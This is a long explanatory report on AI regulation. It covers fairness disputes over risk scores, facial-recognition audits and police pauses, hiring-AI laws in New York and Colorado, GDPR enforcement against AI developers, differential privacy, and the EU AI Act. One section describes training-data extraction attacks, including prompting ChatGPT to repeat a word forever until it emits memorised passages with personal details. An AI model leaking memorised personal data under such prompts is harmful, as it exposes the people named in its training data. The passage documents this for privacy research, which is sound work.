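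The same problem arises with calibration in the strict sense, which applies to every score and not only to a single cut-off. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) examines calibration alongside two other conditions, equal average scores for the two groups' reoffenders and equal average scores for their non-reoffenders. No score can satisfy all three outside special cases, such as when the two groups reoffend at the same rate or prediction is perfect.

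A law that demands "fairness" without defining it therefore leaves the most important decision, which measure of fairness to use, to someone else. A vendor can report whichever measure its product passes, as Northpointe did, while a critic reports one it fails. Legislators have to decide which errors matter most, which depends on what happens to the people a system flags. False positives are very serious if a high score keeps someone in jail, but if it leads to extra help, as some risk scores are meant to, missing people who need that help may be worse. Chouldechova similarly describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

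American courts kept using COMPAS. In July 2016, two months after ProPublica's investigation appeared, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score at sentencing, as long as the score did not decide the sentence and reports to judges carried warnings about its limits. The investigation prompted a great deal of research but did not lead to a standard that Northpointe had to meet.

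### Gender Shades and the power of naming companies

People agree on a measure more easily when nobody disputes the right answer. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) was an algorithmic audit, a structured test of a system by someone other than its builders. It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly light-skinned people, so a product could do well on them while failing on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type on a six-point scale.

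Overall accuracy ranged from 88% to 94%, but error rates were between 21% and 35% for darker-skinned women and no more than 1% for lighter-skinned men. Poor photographs from some of the African parliaments could have caused this difference, but Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern when they checked the South African pictures separately, which were of high quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types.

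The companies received the results privately in December 2017, about two months before the public did. In August 2018 researchers repeated the test, adding Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos. They published the results in 2019.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Same group, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
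| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within about six months of receiving the results, and IBM did so within 66 days. Naming several competitors at once probably helped, because none of them wanted to be the last with a bad result. The companies also didn't have to give up revenue or performance to satisfy the critics, because their products became more accurate overall.

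The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody had tested either company's product in 2017, so both products may also have improved from a worse starting point. The repairs also may not have carried over to other uses of the same technology. The audit tested how well products guessed a person's sex, whereas the police use facial recognition to identify people. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, tested 189 algorithms that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

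Companies can also be lenient when they test their own software. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the test, while outside researchers measured 17%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

### The pause in police sales

Better accuracy did not satisfy critics who thought the police should not have facial recognition at all. Civil-rights groups cited *Gender Shades* in letters to Amazon, and several cities, including San Francisco, banned their own agencies from using the technology. The large vendors announced limits only in June 2020, during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition. Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until a federal law regulated the technology. Amazon announced a one-year pause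 on police use of its product, Rekognition, and said in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that it hoped Congress would use the time to pass suitable rules.

Congress passed no such law. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021, and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had campaigned for the pause, responded that the technology was as dangerous as it had been a year earlier (ACLU, 2021). In September 2026, legislators revived a bill that would require federal biometric systems to have explicit authorisation from Congress, according to *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026).

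The pledges were narrower than they had sounded. In January 2024 the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was using Rekognition. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports Amazon's defence that the pause covered only police use of the face-comparison feature in criminal investigations, and that Rekognition has many other functions. The FBI would not say which functions it used. Archived copies of Amazon's terms show the words "criminal investigations" from 26 June 2020, about two weeks after the announcement. A former employee has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon sold the service to UK police. Amazon disputes this, as Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* notes.

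IBM returned to facial recognition in 2023, when it won a contract with Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, for a system that compares faces with a database for immigration control and police investigations. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* puts the contract's value at £54.7 million. Liberty Investigates' *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* reports that in September 2020 IBM had described this kind of matching as the type most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling. A company spokesman said that the contract involved no mass surveillance and that IBM had kept its promise. IBM can make this defence because its original pledge referred to "general-purpose" facial recognition, but few people who read the pledge in 2020 would have expected such a contract.

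A pause by three companies could not end police use of facial recognition, because specialist vendors kept selling it. Pressure on the police has achieved more in some cities. Detroit police had bought their system from one such vendor, DataWorks Plus, and arrested three black people after false matches, including a woman who was eight months pregnant. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 9 in 2025. Searches were already falling before a 2024 legal settlement forced the police to tighten their rules, but they fell most steeply afterwards.

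In Milwaukee, a public hearing was enough to make the police chief ban the use of facial recognition technology the next day. At the hearing, on 5 February 2026, the city's Fire and Police Commission heard more than three hours of testimony, most of it hostile. Commissioners also learned that the police were still asking other agencies to run searches for them and had no written procedure of their own. *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026) describes one commissioner telling the police that community opposition alone would decide the question for her, however good the technology was. The commission had lost its power to make policy in 2023 but could still issue orders to the chief, and *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* (Jannene, 2026) reports that three members had spoken openly of doing so.

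*Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (Blake, 2026) reports that the Milwaukee ban was still in place in September, although cases involving earlier searches were still going through the courts. The ban is a directive from the police chief, so a later chief could withdraw it without a vote.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City tried to make audits routine, so they wouldn't depend on researchers choosing a target. Its Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. Employers who use such software must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates that they use it. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls the law one of the first in the world to require an independent audit of an algorithm for bias. Enforcement began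 on 5 July 2023, CIO Dive reported.

The city avoided the dispute over COMPAS by specifying which measure auditors must use. For a tool that selects candidates, auditors calculate the percentage of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divide each percentage by the highest one. If the highest is 30%, for white men, and the tool selects 21% of black women, the ratio for black women is 0.7. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The law relies on embarrassment, or on rejected candidates using the figures to sue under another law.

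Few employers published aud reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The law applies only to tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualifies. So an outsider who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company is breaking the law, has concluded that its tool is exempt, or does not use one.

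A later search by Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 public reports up to early November 2024, covering 116 separate audits. That was more than before, though still not many for a city of that size. Gerchick and colleagues note that even some of the auditors do not regard these audits as full evaluations of hiring tools. For example, comparing selection rates does not show whether a tool picks people who can do the job.

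The city did little to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the responsible department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The department relied on complaints to start investigations but had received only two in two years. Most test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software never reached the right office.

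Candidates were unlikely to complain in large numbers, since without a notice they may not know that an employer used software. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Stricter enforcement would produce more published audits, but employers would still have no duty to act on them.

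### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado went further in 2024 with the first state law to impose a general duty to prevent AI discrimination. The Colorado AI Act covered important decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending, education and health care. Developers of high-risk systems, and the businesses and public bodies using them, had a duty to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act*, developers had to tell their customers about possible biases. Organisations using the systems had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year, and both groups had to report discrimination to the state attorney general. Anyone who met these requirements was presumed to have fulfilled the duty unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

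This design addressed two weaknesses of New York's law. It required organisations to look for discrimination and act on it, and it did not rely on rejected applicants to discover the problem first. It did not specify which statistical measure of fairness to use, so courts would have had to judge in each case whether a company's choice was reasonable.

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act but said that it might hold back innovation and competition. Industry groups then campaigned to change it. They mainly argued that small businesses could not afford the compliance programmes that large companies already had. Other critics said that the Act imposed an ideological view of discrimination. Supporters included unions, consumer organisations and civil-rights and privacy groups, who argued that people need protection when software helps decide whether they get a job or a home. Two attempts to amend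 the Act failed in 2025, but the legislature postponed its start to June 2026. No other state had passed a comparable law by then, which made it easier to portray Colorado as a bad place to start a company.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the Act. The company argued that the Act violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) from EPIC, a privacy organisation that opposed weakening the Act. The Justice Department asked to join the case against the state, as part of a wider federal effort to override state AI laws. The legislature acted before the court could rule on these arguments. Polis had already convened a working group to draft a replacement, SB 26-189, which he signed on 15 May 2026.

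| | 2024 Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk programmes and yearly impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Explanation, correction and appeal | Yes | Only after an adverse decision |
| Employment decisions covered | Hiring and others | Hiring only |
| Exemption for small organisations using the systems | Yes | No |

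Under the new law, an employer must tell applicants beforehand that it uses automated decision-making technology. If it rejects someone, it must explain the software's role in plain language, let the applicant correct wrong personal data, and offer to have a person reconsider the decision where this is "commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, and an organisation that breaks them has 60 days to fix the violation before it faces a penalty. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

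These rights help an individual whom the software has misjudged, such as an applicant who discovers that it mixed up her employment record with someone else's. The rights are much less useful against discrimination between groups, because a biased tool can work from accurate data. A woman who learns that software ranked her low doesn't know whether it ranked most women low, and the yearly assessment that might have revealed this is gone.

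The replacement law states that existing anti-discrimination law applies to both developers and the organisations using their systems. A developer may escape liability if a customer uses its product in a way it did not intend, but the customer cannot use a contract to pass its own liability back to the developer. Notices may also help people sue, since they will at least know that software was involved. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that a start-up may prefer this arrangement because it can avoid spending money on compliance and risk being sued instead, while a large, cautious company may prefer detailed rules so that it knows when it has done enough. EPIC objects that individuals cannot sue under the new law itself and that too many industries are exempt.

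The industry campaign succeeded before the 2024 Act could take effect, so nobody knows whether the Act's duty of care would have reduced discrimination or mainly produced paperwork. Illinois has kept a simpler rule. It amended its Human Rights Act from 1 January 2026 to forbid the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and to require notice (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). This rule creates no new compliance programme for a business lobby to attack, but like Colorado's replacement law, it mostly works after the harm has occurred.

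### Disparate impact without federal enforcement

How much protection existing law gives depends on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be illegal if it excludes one group much more than another. The US Supreme Court adopted it in 1971 in a case about an employer that required high-school diplomas and test scores for jobs that did not need them. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the employer loses if it refused an equally good alternative that does less harm.

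The doctrine of disparate impact suits AI because a plaintiff doesn't have to prove intent. A hiring model that ranks candidates without career breaks higher will reject more women, even if its designers never thought about sex. Disparate treatment, the other main theory, usually requires a plaintiff to show that someone meant to discriminate, and in this case anyone involved may not have.

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job-discrimination complaints, then decided to close those that rested on disparate impact alone, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The administration argues that the doctrine treats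 unequal results as proof of wrongdoing and so pushes employers to take race into account to avoid lawsuits. This is a real difficulty for anyone adjusting a hiring model, since in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out a promotion exam because too few black candidates passed. Civil-rights groups reply that without the doctrine, an employer could legally use a tool that excluded most older or black applicants, as long as nobody intended that result.

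An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue. The most important case so far is against Workday, whose software many large employers use to screen applications. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023 after more than 100 employers that used its software rejected him. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that the company could still be liable as the employers' agent, because its software allegedly did part of their screening. In May 2025 she let the age-discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday told the court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue, so even a small award per person could be very expensive. Neither ruling decided whether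 the software discriminates. To prove that it does, the plaintiffs will need data that Workday and its customers hold.

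## How privacy law constrains AI developers

Workers in the European Union (EU) can sometimes obtain the kind of data that Mobley needs without first suing for discrimination. Six Uber drivers used their right of access under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, to ask how the company's software matched them with passengers, set prices and used their ratings. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* reports that in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and a rival, Ola, to hand over certain personal data and explain some of their automated decisions.

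Privacy law was further developed than fairness law when chatbots arrived. The GDPR had applied since May 2018 and covers almost any use of information about an identifiable person, so it applied to AI without a new law. It also binds companies elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Before using personal data, a company needs one of six legal grounds, such as the person's consent. The company must be able to prove that it has one, whereas an American job applicant who suspects that a hiring tool is biased has to find the evidence herself.

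Individuals can ask a company to show, correct or delete their data, and they can object to some uses. Every EU country has a permanent data protection authority, which can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The authority can also order the company to stop processing data. Such an order is often a more serious threat to an AI developer than a fine, because a chatbot cannot operate if it is barred from processing its users' data.

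### How a complaint becomes an order

Anyone in the EU can complain to their national authority free of charge, and a non-profit group can do it on their behalf. The Austrian group noyb, which the lawyer Max Schrems founded, has brought many of the complaints about AI. If the company has its main European establishment in another EU country, that country's authority leads the case. Many large American technology companies have theirs in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads many of the most important cases.

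The lead authority gathers evidence and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the authorities cannot settle an objection, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit, takes a binding vote. The lead authority then issues the order, which the company can challenge in court. The process can take years. Agence Europe's *EU Council formalises streamlining of GDPR rules for data transfers between countries* (2025) reports that governments approved new rules in November 2025 to help authorities coordinate and handle cross-border complaints faster.

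National authorities can sometimes act more quickly. Any national authority can act on its own territory against a company that has no establishment in the EU. In an emergency, an authority can also impose a measure lasting up to three months on a company that another country's authority supervises.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, to stop processing Italian users' data. The Garante could act alone because OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it on 28 April.

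To restore ChatGPT in Italy, OpenAI published a fuller explanation of the data it used for training and gave Europeans a form for objecting to that use of their data. It asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's consent. It gave users everywhere a setting that kept their new conversations out of training. But it did not retrain or withdraw the model. OpenAI told the Garante that it had no technical means of correcting false statements about people, and offered to remove them instead.

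The Garante kept investigating, and in December 2024 it announced a fine of €15 million. According to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, the regulator had concluded that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* lists other alleged breaches, including failing to report the March 2023 fault and having no system to verify users' ages. OpenAI also had to pay for a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The company called the decision disproportionate and appealed.

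A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later, including the fine and the campaign. The court considered only one of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that the court found Italy had no right to judge OpenAI. By the time of the Garante's decision, OpenAI had made an Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data. If other courts take the same view, a company might escape a nearly finished case by establishing itself in another EU country. No judge has decided the main question of whether OpenAI trained ChatGPT lawfully.

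Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the European record as "one fine, zero survivors". This seems to omit the Garante's €5 million fine in 2025 against Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika. The emergency order of 2023 achieved far more than the fine, because it took effect within days and OpenAI had a reason to cooperate while it was losing a national market.

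### Clearview AI and the uncollected fines

Clearview AI, an American company, sells a search engine for faces, mainly to the police. By 2020 it had copied more than three billion photographs from websites and social media without asking anyone, and the collection has since grown to tens of billions. The software turns each face into a template, a string of numbers that it can compare with the template of a face in a new photograph.

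In 2020 Matthias Marx, a German computer scientist, complained to the Hamburg authority after learning that Clearview held pictures of him. The authority decided in 2021 that the company had to delete the template of his face, but the decision applied only to him. After campaign groups complained in several countries, other authorities fined Clearview and ordered it to stop collecting their residents' faces and to delete those it had.

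| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, and €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the order |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The EU fines come to about €96 million, and Clearview appears to have paid none of it. The company has no office or customers in the EU and says that the GDPR does not apply to it. European authorities have no Clearview assets to seize, and they cannot count on American courts to collect a foreign regulator's fine. In Britain, Clearview persuaded a tribunal in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and sent the case back. In the same month, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, partly because Clearview's managers could be prosecuted if they travelled to Europe.

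European authorities had more success with Clearview's potential customers. Sweden's authority, for example, fined the country's police in 2021 for using the service. But an Illinois law did more to change the company's business. It requires companies to get consent before capturing someone's face template, and it allows individuals to sue. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union and agreed to stop selling most private businesses access to its database nationwide. It kept the database and continued selling access to American police.

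### Meta's pause and return

In 2024 Meta announced that from 26 June it would train AI on the public posts of adults who use Facebook and Instagram in Europe, including posts from many years earlier. Instead of asking for consent, Meta planned to rely on "legitimate interest", another of the GDPR's six grounds for processing personal data. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) sets out three conditions for using this ground. The company must have a lawful and precisely stated interest and need the data to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest.

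On 6 June 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to data protection authorities in eleven countries about Meta's AI training plan. Eight days later, Meta paused the plan at the Irish authority's request. The Irish authority then asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for an opinion that would apply across Europe. In December the EDPB answered that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for AI training, but that a developer must justify each case.

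Meta started training on the posts on 27 May 2025, eleven months later than planned. The Irish authority said Meta had made its notices clearer, given users more time and a simpler objection form, and added measures to remove identifying details. Meta excluded private messages and children's accounts, as it had already planned in 2024. A German consumer group asked a court in Cologne to stop the training, and the court refused.

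The delay hurt Meta, but the company kept its original plan almost unchanged. People still had to opt out, and many will have missed the notice or not understood it. Meta had also launched its AI assistant in the EU two months before the training began, with models not trained on European users' posts. This makes it harder for Meta to show that it needs the data, as it is required to do, although it argued that the posts would help its models understand European languages and humour.

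### American orders to delete models

Most Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure, but the United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, relies mainly on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so it often has to show that a company broke a promise. The penalty can be severe. The FTC has made several companies destroy both the data and the models they built with it.

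The best-known case concerns Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The company told users that it would apply face recognition to their pictures only if they switched the feature on, but for most users it was on by default, and for a time they could not turn it off. Everalbum also kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts. It used faces from users' pictures to develop recognition software, which it sold to other businesses. In a 2021 settlement, it paid no fine but agreed to delete the wrongly kept photographs and every model it had developed with users' pictures.

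WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to delete algorithms it had built with data from children whose parents had not consented. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar condition in 2023 and a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. Its cameras had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and the FTC said this happened more often in mostly black and Asian neighbourhoods.

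Deleting a model removes the benefit of breaking the rules, which a small fine does not. But the FTC has ordered this only for specialised models, which a company can rebuild from lawful data fairly cheaply. The EDPB's 2024 opinion says European authorities can also order a developer to erase an unlawfully trained model. For a leading chatbot, this could destroy hundreds of millions of dollars of work and cut off millions of users, which is probably why no authority has ordered it.

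### How models reproduce personal data

A language model learns to predict the next word of its training text, and sometimes it does this by memorising passages, particularly ones that occur many times. In a 2021 paper, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate hundreds of thousands of text samples. They selected 1,800 to which the model assigned unusually high probability and compared them with the training data. The model had copied 604 of them, and some contained names, telephone numbers and email addresses.

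In 2023, a second team found that ChatGPT had also memorised some of its training data. When the researchers told it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, it eventually stopped and began to output passages from that data. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to behave like a helpful assistant, which hid the memorised text from ordinary users but did not remove it from the model.

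Developers can reduce memorisation by deleting duplicate passages from the data before training. In one experiment, this made models produce memorised text about ten times less often. Deleting duplicates does not help someone whose details appear only once in the data but are unusual enough for the model to memorise.

These findings matter legally because the GDPR applies to a model itself only if the model contains personal data. Developers have argued that weights are just numbers. The EDPB responded that a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it is insignificant.

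### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result. Suppose that D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's record, M is a procedure that involves some chance, and S is any set of possible results. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every choice of D, D′ and S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

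Changing one person's record can make any result at most e^ε times more likely. When ε is 0, each result is equally likely whatever the record contains. This gives perfect privacy, but the results are useless because they cannot depend on anybody's data. A larger ε allows more accurate results but gives less protection.

For example, a survey might ask people whether they have ever taken an illegal drug. Each person secretly flips a coin before answering. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. Someone who has taken drugs therefore says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who has not says "yes" with probability 1/4. The larger probability is three times the smaller, and the same is true for the answer "no", so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

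Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular woman has taken drugs. If she answers "yes", the chance rises only to about 43%, because her answer might reflect the coin toss. The researchers can still estimate the share of people who have taken drugs. If a fraction q of the answers are "yes", the true share is about 2 × (q − 1/4), so 350 "yes" answers from 1,000 people give an estimate of 20%.

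This method makes the survey less accurate. In this example, the margin of error is about 2.4 times as large as it would be if everyone told the truth, so the researchers would need nearly six times as many people for the same accuracy.

To train a model with differential privacy, a developer limits how much each training example can change the weights and adds random noise to every update. Google trains the word-prediction models in its phone keyboard this way, and Apple uses differential privacy to learn which emoji and image requests are popular. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained with differential privacy from the start, with a privacy-loss bound (ε) no greater than 2. Google found no detectable memorisation, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee also applied to single passages of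 about 800 words, so it protected a person less if they appeared in many documents.

No developer of a leading chatbot is known to have trained its main model this way. Losing five years of progress would be commercially disastrous, and no privacy law requires developers to use the method.

### Why deleting one person is hard

Unlike a database, a trained model does not keep each record in its own place, so a company cannot simply delete one and leave the others alone. Each example slightly changes a very large number of weights, and later examples change the same weights again. A model may also have learnt about one person from pages that many other people wrote.

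The only sure way to remove a person's data from a trained model is to retrain the model without it, which for a leading model takes months and is very expensive. A cheaper design divides the training data into parts and trains a separate small model on each, so the developer has to retrain only one of them after a deletion request. But a group of small models usually performs worse than one large model trained on all the data.

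Researchers have therefore tried to make a finished model forget, for example by training it further to give wrong or empty answers about the person. This often suppresses the information without erasing it. In one 2024 study, models treated this way still retained about 21% of what they were meant to forget. When the researchers stored the models' weights less precisely, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%.

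Companies usually filter the output instead. When a public figure complained that ChatGPT got his date of birth wrong, OpenAI said it could block answers about him but could not correct the date. A filter may satisfy someone who wants to stop strangers from reading about him, but it does not meet the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. Anyone who obtains the model's weights can also run it without the filter.

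### The EU's proposal to ease the rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would add an article to the GDPR stating that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The Commission argues that clearer rules would help European companies innovate, and expects the whole package to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The Commission has said that it does not intend to weaken protection, according to a note by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, but it did not carry out an impact assessment to check whether the changes would do so.

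The AI article changed several times during negotiations. Governments moved it to the law's non-binding preamble in May 2026, and Ireland, which took over the chair in July, restored it in September. The Council agreed its position on 21 October. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position. Germany's objections, as far as he describes them, were mostly about cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, so its vote does not show that it opposed the AI article.

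EU governments rejected one of the Commission's most far-reaching proposals, which would have narrowed the definition of personal data so that information might fall outside the GDPR even if it could be used to identify someone. White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that data protection authorities had also objected.

The Council's text protects people less than the Commission's in another respect. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object to AI training, according to TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l’UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l’AI*, while the Council refers to the GDPR's ordinary right, which a company can sometimes override. The Council would also let developers process some sensitive data, such as health information, that remains in their training material if they apply safeguards.

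Privacy groups strongly oppose the article. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it a "digital expropriation" and claims that it would let companies use almost any personal data for AI without asking. It also says that existing law already includes the safeguards the Council mentions, and that the article would mainly benefit American companies that have collected data for decades. The claim about almost any data is overstated. TecnoAndroid reports that, under the Council's text, building an AI system is not in itself a legitimate interest, so a company would still have to explain why it needs the data and weigh the effects on people.

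European Law Blog objects more carefully that declaring in advance that AI can serve a legitimate interest might influence how regulators and courts judge the other two conditions. The proposed article also covers the operation of AI, not only its development, so it would apply to the questions people type into a chatbot. Someone who asks for advice about her sister's illness gives the company her sister's data too, without her sister knowing.

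At the end of November 2026, none of this was law. Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, and *EU lawmakers target February 2027 for vote on digital simplification laws* (Tar, 2026) reports that members were aiming to vote that month. Members of Parliament may be harder to persuade than the governments. MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* describes a draft report in Parliament that would strengthen privacy protection and drop some of the measures meant to make compliance easier.

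### Notices, opt-outs and launch dates

So far, privacy law has had more effect on how and when AI products reach Europeans than on which models companies train. OpenAI reopened ChatGPT in Italy with the same model, and Meta got most of the posts it wanted for training. Clearview lost customers but kept its database. Individuals still benefit, because someone who opts out in time keeps her future conversations or posts out of training.

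Privacy law has changed how developers train AI models in a few cases. The FTC's deletion orders are the clearest examples, though they involved small models. In August 2024 Ireland's data protection authority took the social network X to court, and X agreed not to train its chatbot Grok on posts it had collected from European users over the previous three months. Some companies may have left out sensitive data to avoid legal trouble, but outsiders would seldom find out.

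Privacy law's main weakness is timing, because a developer can train a model before a regulator knows what data went into it. By then, nobody can cheaply remove one person's data, so regulators must choose between ordering the whole model deleted, which looks excessive, and asking for better privacy notices. They do better when they act before training starts, as the Irish authority did with Meta. But that intervention depended on Meta announcing its plans to users, and a developer that copies text from the open web has no comparable group of users to notify.

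## How concern about safety reached laws and company decisions

Safety campaigners have asked for intervention before a developer trains a model, which privacy regulators rarely manage. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute proposed a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and called on governments to impose the pause if developers refused. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading developer paused, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI.

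The letter's less famous requests, for dedicated AI regulators, outside audits and liability for harm, were more successful. In April 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament, some of them in charge of the EU's AI Act, replied that they shared some of the letter's concerns and intended to write rules for very powerful AI. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, which made it awkward for their companies to oppose all regulation.

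Companies first responded with promises. In July 2023 seven American developers told the White House that they would let outside experts test their models before release. Later that year Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks, documents that list the dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and the safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish such frameworks. None of these promises carried a penalty for breaking them. President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

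### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI according to its use and had no special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. ChatGPT made the gap obvious, but in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of such models should follow codes of conduct rather than binding rules. A month later, negotiators settled on light duties for most general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful.

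The EU AI Act requires the developer of any general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

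These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025 and will apply to older ones from August 2027. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission enforces these rules directly, whereas GDPR cases usually go through the authority of the country where the developer has its European office.

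Most leading developers have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter asks developers to send the Commission a risk report before release, use outside evaluators in most cases, and report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. A developer that does not sign must prove another way that it obeys the law.

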